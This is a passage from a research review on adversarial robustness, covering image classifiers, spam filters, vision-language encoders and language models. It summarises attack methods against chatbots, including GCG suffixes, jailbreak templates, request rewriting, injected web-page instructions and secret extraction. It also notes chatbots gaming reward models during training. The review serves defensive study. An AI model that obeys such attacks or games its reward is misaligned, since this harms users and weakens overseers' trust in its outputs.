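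That test may not need labels. The rate at which two robust networks give the same answer on attacked images is also linearly related between familiar and new data, with an R² of 0.99 for one new CIFAR-10 test set and 0.95 for impulse noise. Li and colleagues conclude that an existing method for estimating clean accuracy from unlabelled images should also work for robust accuracy.

If the linear trends between robust accuracy on familiar and new data continued to perfect robustness on familiar data, robust accuracy on new data would be only 66% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. These figures are rough extrapolations, because no network is close to that point, but they suggest that improving robustness on familiar data will not close the gap. More training data, newer architectures and larger models all raised robust accuracy on new data, mostly in line with their gains on familiar data.

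Methods designed only for natural changes in images do not protect against attacks. CARD-Deck led RobustBench's separate ranking for common corruptions when Li and colleagues tested it. It classified 83.5% of the new images correctly without an attack, but under attack at 8/255 its accuracy was only 0.5% on new images and 1.0% on familiar ones.

### A new task after fine-tuning

A network trained for robustness on ImageNet can be a good starting point for another task. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* took a large ConvNeXt trained for robustness at 8/255 on ImageNet and adapted it to three smaller datasets with robust fine-tuning. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.77% on Flowers-102, which covers 102 kinds of flower, 58.17% on CIFAR-10 and 34.24% on CIFAR-100. The large ConvNeXt was more robust than the small one on ImageNet, and it stayed 2 to 4 points ahead on each new dataset.

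The CIFAR-10 result compares well with the 54.37% that Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 reached without generated images. ImageNet training may partly make up for the lack of generated images, although the ConvNeXt is also more than twice as large. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from *robust* training on ImageNet, because it did not include a network trained normally on ImageNet and then fine-tuned the same way. It also does not show whether robustness would last through ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, which many teams do with a downloaded model.

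### Spam filters and unfamiliar attacks

Text messages allow a cleaner test of transfer between attacks because the kinds of change are easy to separate. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, a language model, to detect spam and tested it against nine ways of altering a message. Most were visible changes to letters or words, such as an added space or a deleted character. The others changed the text's encoding by inserting invisible characters, reversing the display order with control characters, or using homoglyphs, which are letters from another alphabet that look the same as ordinary ones.

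They then retrained BERT with examples of only two attacks, inserted letters and invisible characters. The table shows the share of altered spam that BERT still detected after this training and after training on all nine attacks. It omits the two attacks used in the narrower training.

| Attack | Before | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
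| Deleted character | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Similar-looking character | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |
| Reversed display order | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over almost completely within a family of changes but much less across families. After training on two attacks, BERT missed at most 4% of the spam with visible changes, but 20% of the spam with homoglyphs. An attacker who can choose the method will choose homoglyphs, which also survived delivery to both an Android phone and an iPhone, whereas the control characters that reverse the text did not.

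The evidence for the difference between families is weaker than it appears from the final scores. BERT detected at least 94% of the messages with visible changes before any retraining, so retraining could improve detection only slightly. On homoglyphs, training on two other attacks achieved about two-thirds of the gain from training on all nine, but on added spaces only half, although that attack belongs to the same family as inserted letters. Some of the smaller differences amount to only a few messages in a test set of 300.

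The procedure was also less demanding than adversarial training of image classifiers, because Salman and colleagues generated the altered messages once and added them to the training data instead of recomputing them as the model learned. If they tested the retrained models on the earlier test messages, as they did after training on all nine attacks, a new attack on those models could lower every figure in the last two columns.

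### Better features or a familiar set of changes

One interpretation of these results is that robust training teaches a network better features in general, such as the shapes of objects instead of faint textures. If so, a network that becomes more robust to one attack should also become more robust to others. This holds for different budgets and norms, ReColor and most new data, but not for StAdv or LPA.

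Alternatively, the network may learn to resist the particular set of changes it saw. The failure on rotated images fits this explanation well but doesn't settle the question. Rotating a picture by 30° can change many pixels by far more than 8/255, so the failure may come from the size of the change as much as from its kind. BERT also improved on homoglyphs despite seeing none in training, which counts against the narrowest version of this explanation.

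An experiment in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* separates the two interpretations better because all its tests use norm-bounded attacks. Adding heavy data augmentation to the adversarial training of a small ConvNeXt raised its ℓ∞ accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%, but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy from 42.4% to 38.1% and its ℓ1 accuracy from 18.9% to 14.9%. If the features had simply improved, all three should have risen. With the convolutional stem, the same augmentation did raise all three, by about 5 points each. Whether a gain against the training attack extends to other attacks can therefore depend on the architecture.

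Overall, the evidence favours a version of the second view in which the network learns to resist the changes it saw in training and others that alter the input in similar ways. Nobody has a reliable way to measure that similarity, so a team has to test whether robustness extends to a new kind of change. It can leave one plausible kind out of training, as Salman and colleagues did, and attack the finished model with it. The result estimates performance against an unforeseen attack better than any score on the attacks used in training. The team can then include that kind of change when training the model it deploys.

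## What carries over to language and vision-language models

Language models also give wrong answers to deliberately altered inputs, and adversarial training reduces the problem. But text has no equivalent of the ℓ∞ budgets behind most results for image classifiers, so a claim that a language model is robust depends even more on which changes the tester tried.

### Why text has no natural perturbation budget

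A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 30,000 to 150,000 entries. An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot change a token slightly, the way they can a pixel value. The number of swapped tokens can serve as a rough budget, but it has little to do with meaning. Removing "not" from a film review changes one word and reverses the correct label, while a full paraphrase changes nearly every word and keeps the label the same. No norm on text preserves the correct answer as reliably as a small ℓ∞ budget does for images.

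In a common threat model, the attacker can also add text, appending a few tokens while leaving the original message intact. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10^47 different endings, far too many to try. PGD doesn't work directly either, because a point halfway between two tokens doesn't correspond to any text. The standard gradient-based attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps. It runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats, so each step takes far more computation than a step of PGD.

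Inside the model, each token becomes a vector of numbers, so small changes are possible again. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let an attacker set these vectors directly and optimise them by gradient descent. The vectors grew to more than 1,000 times their ordinary length. Capping the length restores a norm budget, but two vectors that are close together do not necessarily have the same meaning. Attackers also cannot send such vectors through an ordinary interface. The test is mainly useful as a worst case.

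It can also be hard to decide whether an attack has worked. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but people often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply gives real help with something harmful. Much of the clearest evidence on language models therefore comes from classifiers and scoring models.

### Images bring the norm budget back

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns a picture into vectors, which a language model processes along with the user's question. An attacker can still use PGD to perturb the picture's pixel values within an ℓ∞ budget, now with the aim of changing the language model's output.

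Because the encoder is a separate component, a team can make it robust and leave the language model alone. FARE, a method from 2024, does this for CLIP, the encoder in many open models. It fine-tunes the encoder φ so that a perturbed image gets nearly the same vector as the original encoder φ₀ gave the clean one:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\Big].$$

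This is adversarial training with a distance between image vectors in place of the usual loss, so it needs no labels. The vectors for clean images should hardly change, so the language model can use the new encoder without being retrained.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists results at 4/255 for three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The COCO and Flickr30k columns give caption scores, which measure overlap with human captions and can exceed 100. The other two columns give the percentage of questions answered correctly.

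| Model | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 31.0 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 9.1 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 95.4 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 32.4 |

Delta2 used adversarial training twice, first when training CLIP from scratch on web-scale data and again when teaching the whole model to follow instructions. Part of its lead comes from training with a larger perturbation budget. Delta2 trained at 8/255, while the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 and was tested at 4/255. Still, light fine-tuning clearly achieves much less robustness than is possible. Large-scale adversarial training has helped ordinary classifiers too. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 network with a billion parameters that reached 71% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255, about 11 points above the top entry in the RobustBench tables.

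Newer ways of fine-tuning the encoder have added less. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tests several encoders in LLaVA at 8/255, where LLaVA with ordinary CLIP fails almost completely. Its method beats FARE by an average of 1.8 points on captioning and 1.4 points on question answering. Differences this small depend on the quality of the attack. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a sensible procedure: compute new perturbations against each model, run two versions of the attack, and keep the lowest score for each example, including the score on the clean image.

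Robust encoders share some drawbacks with robust image classifiers. When McDonald and colleagues tested LLaVA on 200 clean photographs with 30 possible answers each, the ordinary version chose correctly 69.5% of the time, the FARE version 61.5% and Delta2 62.0%. The robustness also does not extend to natural variation in images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested classification, segmentation and question answering on images with such variation, and robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

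CLIP also has a text encoder, which an attacker can target through the caption or search query. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies the FARE idea to this encoder, keeping the vector for an altered text close to the one for the original. In a search task where the attacker could make two edits, the share of correct items found was on average 10 percentage points higher than with ordinary CLIP. A robust image encoder does not protect against such edits, so a system that accepts both images and text needs both encoders to be robust.

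### Model size and adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public study of scale and robustness in language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used two families of open models: Pythia (7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They turned the models into classifiers by replacing the output layer and fine-tuning on 20,000 examples per task.

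Four of the six classification tasks used existing data. The models had to spot spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, judge which of two replies was more helpful, and judge which was more harmless. In the two artificial tasks, they had to decide whether two passwords matched and which of two words was longer. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chatbots had to refuse harmful requests, and another language model judged their responses.

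Three attacks added tokens to the input. One tried random tokens until some worked, one was GCG with ten tokens, and one, BEAST, built a 25-token ending piece by piece without using gradients. Most of the classification tasks were easy even for small models, and the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of the spam test correctly.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no visible difference. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. Robustness rose steadily with size only on the refusal task, where the models had already had safety training.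 Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from that training.

The effect of attack compute was more regular. Attack success rose smoothly with compute for every model and never levelled off. Larger Pythia models needed more attack steps, but Qwen2.5 models needed about the same number regardless of size.

Howe and colleagues ran adversarial training in rounds. Each round, they attacked 200 training examples with GCG, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models reached a given level of robustness after fewer rounds, and so from fewer examples. They still needed more compute overall, because each round takes more compute on a larger model.

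Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most image experiments, probably in large part because the threat models differ. An ℓ∞ attacker changes the evidence the model relies on, but an attacker who can only append ten tokens leaves all of it in place, so a model can become robust by learning to ignore a strange ending.

### Attacks missing from training

The models' robustness depended on where the attacker put the tokens, as expected if they had learned something so specific. Howe and colleagues tested Pythia spam classifiers trained on GCG suffixes against attacks that placed the tokens elsewhere in the message. When the tokens came 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly with training or stopped improving. No model of any size was reliably robust to tokens at the start, although this test used only one random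 seed.

The defence worked better when the attack used a new search method but stayed in the position used in training. Training on GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training on random tokens gave small models a little protection against GCG, lowering attack success from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models less. Testers should therefore vary the position and form of the attack as well as the algorithm.

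Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found a similar boundary between editing a text and inserting new material. They studied models that score text, including rerankers, which sort search results, and reward models, which grade a chatbot's replies during training. Failure is easy to define for these models because an irrelevant passage should never outscore a relevant one, and adding an unrelated sentence should never raise a reply's score.

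The table shows how many simple edits, such as swapped letters or deleted words, an attacker needed on average to promote a bad text, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. It also shows how often an inserted sentence raised a good text's score.

| Training | Reranker, edits needed | Reranker, insertion success | Reward model, edits needed | Reward model, insertion success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
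| Ordinary | 122 | 21.1% | 98 | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 23.0% | 256 | 1.79% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 0.20% | 163 | 0.03% |
| Combined | 273 | 0.32% | 276 | 0.03% |

Training a reranker against either edits or insertions made it slightly weaker against the other, but training a reward model on insertions also made it more resistant to edits. Combined training, which added gradient-guided swaps and small changes to the token vectors, protected against each attack nearly as well as training on that attack alone, or better.

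The combined training barely affected ordinary performance. The reward models' average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%, and the rerankers' search quality improved slightly. But the robustness was modest. With the full 512 steps, simple edits still defeated the combined reward model 62.7% of the time, and replacements suggested by another language model defeated it 97% of the time. These results therefore don't show that training could make models strongly robust without reducing their ordinary performance.

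Even modest robustness had a practical use. A chatbot trained against a reward model tends to find replies that score well without being good, so it acts as a kind of attacker. Tamber and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama chatbot with ordinary and robust reward models. With the robust ones, the chatbot drifted less from its starting point, and an AI judge preferred its replies in about 46% of comparisons. The judge preferred the ordinary version's replies in 39–43%, and the rest were ties. The effect is small but statistically significant.

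### The balance between attack and defence

Both sides benefit from more compute, so what matters in the long run is who benefits faster. Howe and colleagues plotted this for Pythia on the spam task. The horizontal axis is the compute D that the defender spent on adversarial training, and the vertical axis is the compute A that an attacker then needed to succeed on 2% of inputs. Both scales are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

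$$A \propto D^{\,s}.$$

With a slope of 1, doubling the compute used for adversarial training doubles the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, so the rate stays at 2% if both sides double their compute. With a slope of 0.5, quadrupling the defender's compute only doubles what the attacker needs. If the attacker also quadruples their compute, they have twice what a 2% success rate requires, and more attacks succeed.

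The slope was below 1 for every model size, so attackers gained an advantage whenever both sides increased compute at the same rate. Defenders fared even worse against attacks that were new to the model. However, the lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, so an attacker needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute. A defender who increases model size along with adversarial training moves from one line to the next, and the path across the lines can be steeper than any single line. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking could eventually require more compute than defending if this trend continues.

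That is an extrapolation from one kind of defence, and GCG needs a lot of compute to generate training examples. Methods that work on the model's internal vectors need less and might improve the slope. The plot also compares growth rates rather than total compute. Because a defender trains once but attackers need compute for every attack, even an unfavourable slope may be tolerable if attacks require enough compute to begin with.

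Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used Howe and colleagues' public data to ask how the cost of reaching a fixed level of robustness grows with model size. Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes, which prevents a researcher from choosing the method that gives the neatest answer. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% on the spam task, under GCG with 128 steps, with clean accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. Across eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the necessary defence compute grew as

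$$N^{0.60},$$

with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78.

A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much adversarial training compute. All Pythia models saw the same amount of text in pretraining, so their pretraining compute grows in proportion to model size. Adversarial training compute therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The other three tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, though the estimate for word length was too uncertain to pass Canale's preregistered test of whether adversarial training compute grows clearly more slowly than model size.

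This is consistent with the attackers' advantage in the earlier plot. Canale fixed the number of attack steps, so the attacker's compute grew only with the compute needed to run the model. The result does not cover attackers who also take more steps.

The exponent may also be too low. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only five, and they strengthened the training attack more slowly for small models. This probably inflated the small models' compute figures. The four smallest sizes shared one recipe, but the interval for those alone runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question. The exponent also depends on the training attack. After training on random tokens, no model reached the target.

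The result justifies tests on frontier models but does not support a forecast for them, and Canale makes no claim about them. The largest model in the analysis was hundreds of times smaller than one with a trillion parameters, and the task was spam classification rather than open-ended conversation. Even if the same law held at a trillion parameters, the interval for its exponent implies that the necessary compute would be anywhere from 12 to about 100 times that of the 2.6-billion-parameter model. The main implication is that adversarial training need not require prohibitive compute as models grow, at least against a narrow, known attack.

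### Cheap and expensive attacks

Attackers don't have to use GCG. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they need instead of the number of attempts. It tests three ways to get chatbots to comply with harmful requests: GCG, a second language model that rewrites the request after each refusal, and ready-made templates that disguise the request. For three Qwen2.5 models, the table shows the average compute (in trillions of operations) needed to succeed on half of the requests, and the success rate after ten attempts.

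| Parameters | GCG, compute | Rewriting, compute | Templates, compute | GCG, success | Rewriting, success | Templates, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 97% | 94% |

GCG required 20 times as many resources against the largest model as against the smallest, while templates required only 2.8 times as many. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects strongly against resource-intensive attacks but hardly at all against attacks that need few resources.

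The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but "strongly" overstates the evidence. GCG runs the target model about 130 times per step, so each step on a model 15 times larger takes about 15 times as much compute, even if the model is no harder to fool. Resistance to the attack accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.3. The success rates are better evidence and do show a real difference, falling 26 points for GCG and 5 for templates. Ten steps is also a very short run for GCG, since Howe and colleagues used up to 128.

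Later training can also undo robustness. Tulu 3, an open eight-billion-parameter model, has a published version from each stage of its training. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the model had learned from example conversations, 67% after training on data about which replies are preferred, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Rewritten requests succeeded less often against a version of Qwen3 with extra safety training than against the original (75% instead of 98%), but GCG succeeded more often (67% instead of 36%). The safety training had used natural-sounding prompts, which look nothing like the endings GCG adds to requests. A team should therefore test the version it will release, using both simple and sophisticated attacks.

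### Does capacity make learning from examples more robust?

Language models can also pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, which is known as in-context learning. An attacker who controls some of those examples can mislead the model. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, derived a bound on the damage for a simplified model, with one layer and linear attention, that learns linear regression tasks. If the attacker can shift the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ, the worst-case error is at most

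$$R_0 + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where R₀ is the error without an attack, d the number of input values, m the size of each attention head, and N here the number of examples in the prompt. For a fixed tolerable loss, the bound guarantees safety up to a shift proportional to √m, so heads four times as large double the guaranteed range. Zhang and colleagues also derive that the number of extra examples needed to offset an attack grows with ρ².

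The link to capacity is less firm than the title suggests. The factor √(d/m) comes from an assumption about how the model's sensitivity falls as m grows, and the paper's bound on the sensitivity of the regression does not contain m. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove that the error is smaller.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds in practice by flipping the labels of some examples given to 21 pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model stayed above 70% accuracy with up to 44% of labels flipped, and the 3-billion model did so with up to 59%. The 7-billion model did slightly worse than the 3-billion one in a test with fewer examples. Models that could not do the task even without an attack had almost no robustness at any size.

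A tolerance above 50% is odd, though, because a model that learns from examples with mostly wrong labels should give wrong answers. Models that still got over 70% right must have relied partly on what they had learned about the task in earlier training, so this experiment measures resistance to learning from the examples as well as robust learning. It does agree with Howe and colleagues' results that parameter count alone is a poor guide.

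### More reasoning at run time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their operators can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more robust without adversarial training on the attacks. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to change the answer. With the attacker's effort held constant, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

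Longer reasoning is an attractive defence because the defender doesn't need to know the attack in advance, and it tends to improve ordinary answers too. But the gains were much smaller against human attackers. Forty testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a forbidden reply at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between.

Zaremba and colleagues found several exceptions, the most important of which occurs when the policy is unclear. When attackers could rephrase a harmful request freely, they soon found wordings for which a helpful answer did not clearly break the rules. More reasoning made no difference, because it can help a model apply a rule but can't supply a missing one.

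An attacker can also interfere with the reasoning itself. Some prompts made o1-mini reason less, which made other attacks more effective, though a monitor can flag unusually short reasoning. Average robustness improves with the reasoning budget, but very long reasoning in a particular case can be a bad sign. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

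Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models. They held the reasoning to set lengths, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting it off or prompting the model to continue. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, ignored about 35% of injected instructions at the shortest length and 75% at the longest. It also avoided revealing a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed, as in the earlier results.

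The picture reversed when they checked the reasoning text as well as the final answer. The share of cases in which the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model was free of the injected content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. If each token has a small chance p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that L tokens reveal it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^L .$$

With p at one in 10,000, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attack. A secret is lost as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but an injected instruction does no harm if the model mentions it only to reject it. Hiding the reasoning helps, although Wu and colleagues point out that a model may call outside tools while it reasons, and that attackers can sometimes get it to reveal the hidden text.

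More reasoning has brought only modest gains against perturbed images. McDonald and colleagues report that OpenAI's model made errors on 39% of a set of attacked photographs when it reasoned longest, down from 46%. They suspected that a model must perceive an image roughly correctly before it can reason about it, and tested this with 200 photographs perturbed by up to 16/255. The attacker had computed the perturbations on other models. The table gives accuracy on the attacked photographs when models answered directly and when they reasoned first. The last two models in the table chose from 1,000 possible answers instead of 30.

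| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 13.0% | 18.0% |

Only the two models with robust encoders improved by a statistically significant amount. This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems, because ordinary LLaVA gained 6.5 points and the FARE version 9.5, a gap of only six photographs. A separate experiment with a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model supports the hypothesis better. Thousands of tokens of reasoning brought significant gains only after McDonald and colleagues had fine-tuned the model's image encoder for robustness. The encoder mattered more than the reasoning, since switching from ordinary CLIP to FARE added 18 points before the model had reasoned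 at all.

White-box attacks gave a similar ranking. McDonald and colleagues asked each LLaVA model about an object's shape, colour or texture, and used PGD to try to force a wrong answer. As a crude way to add computation, they repeated a sentence with the correct description up to five times in the prompt. At a budget of 64/255, this raised the average number of attack steps from 6.2 to 7.4 for ordinary LLaVA and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2. An attack of 63 steps still takes little compute, but the budget was eight times the one Delta2 was trained for, and at 16/255 no attack on Delta2 succeeded within 100 steps. Some of the successes at 64/255 were also questionable. For example, the attack had to redraw a football with flat sides and corners to make Delta2 call it a cube.
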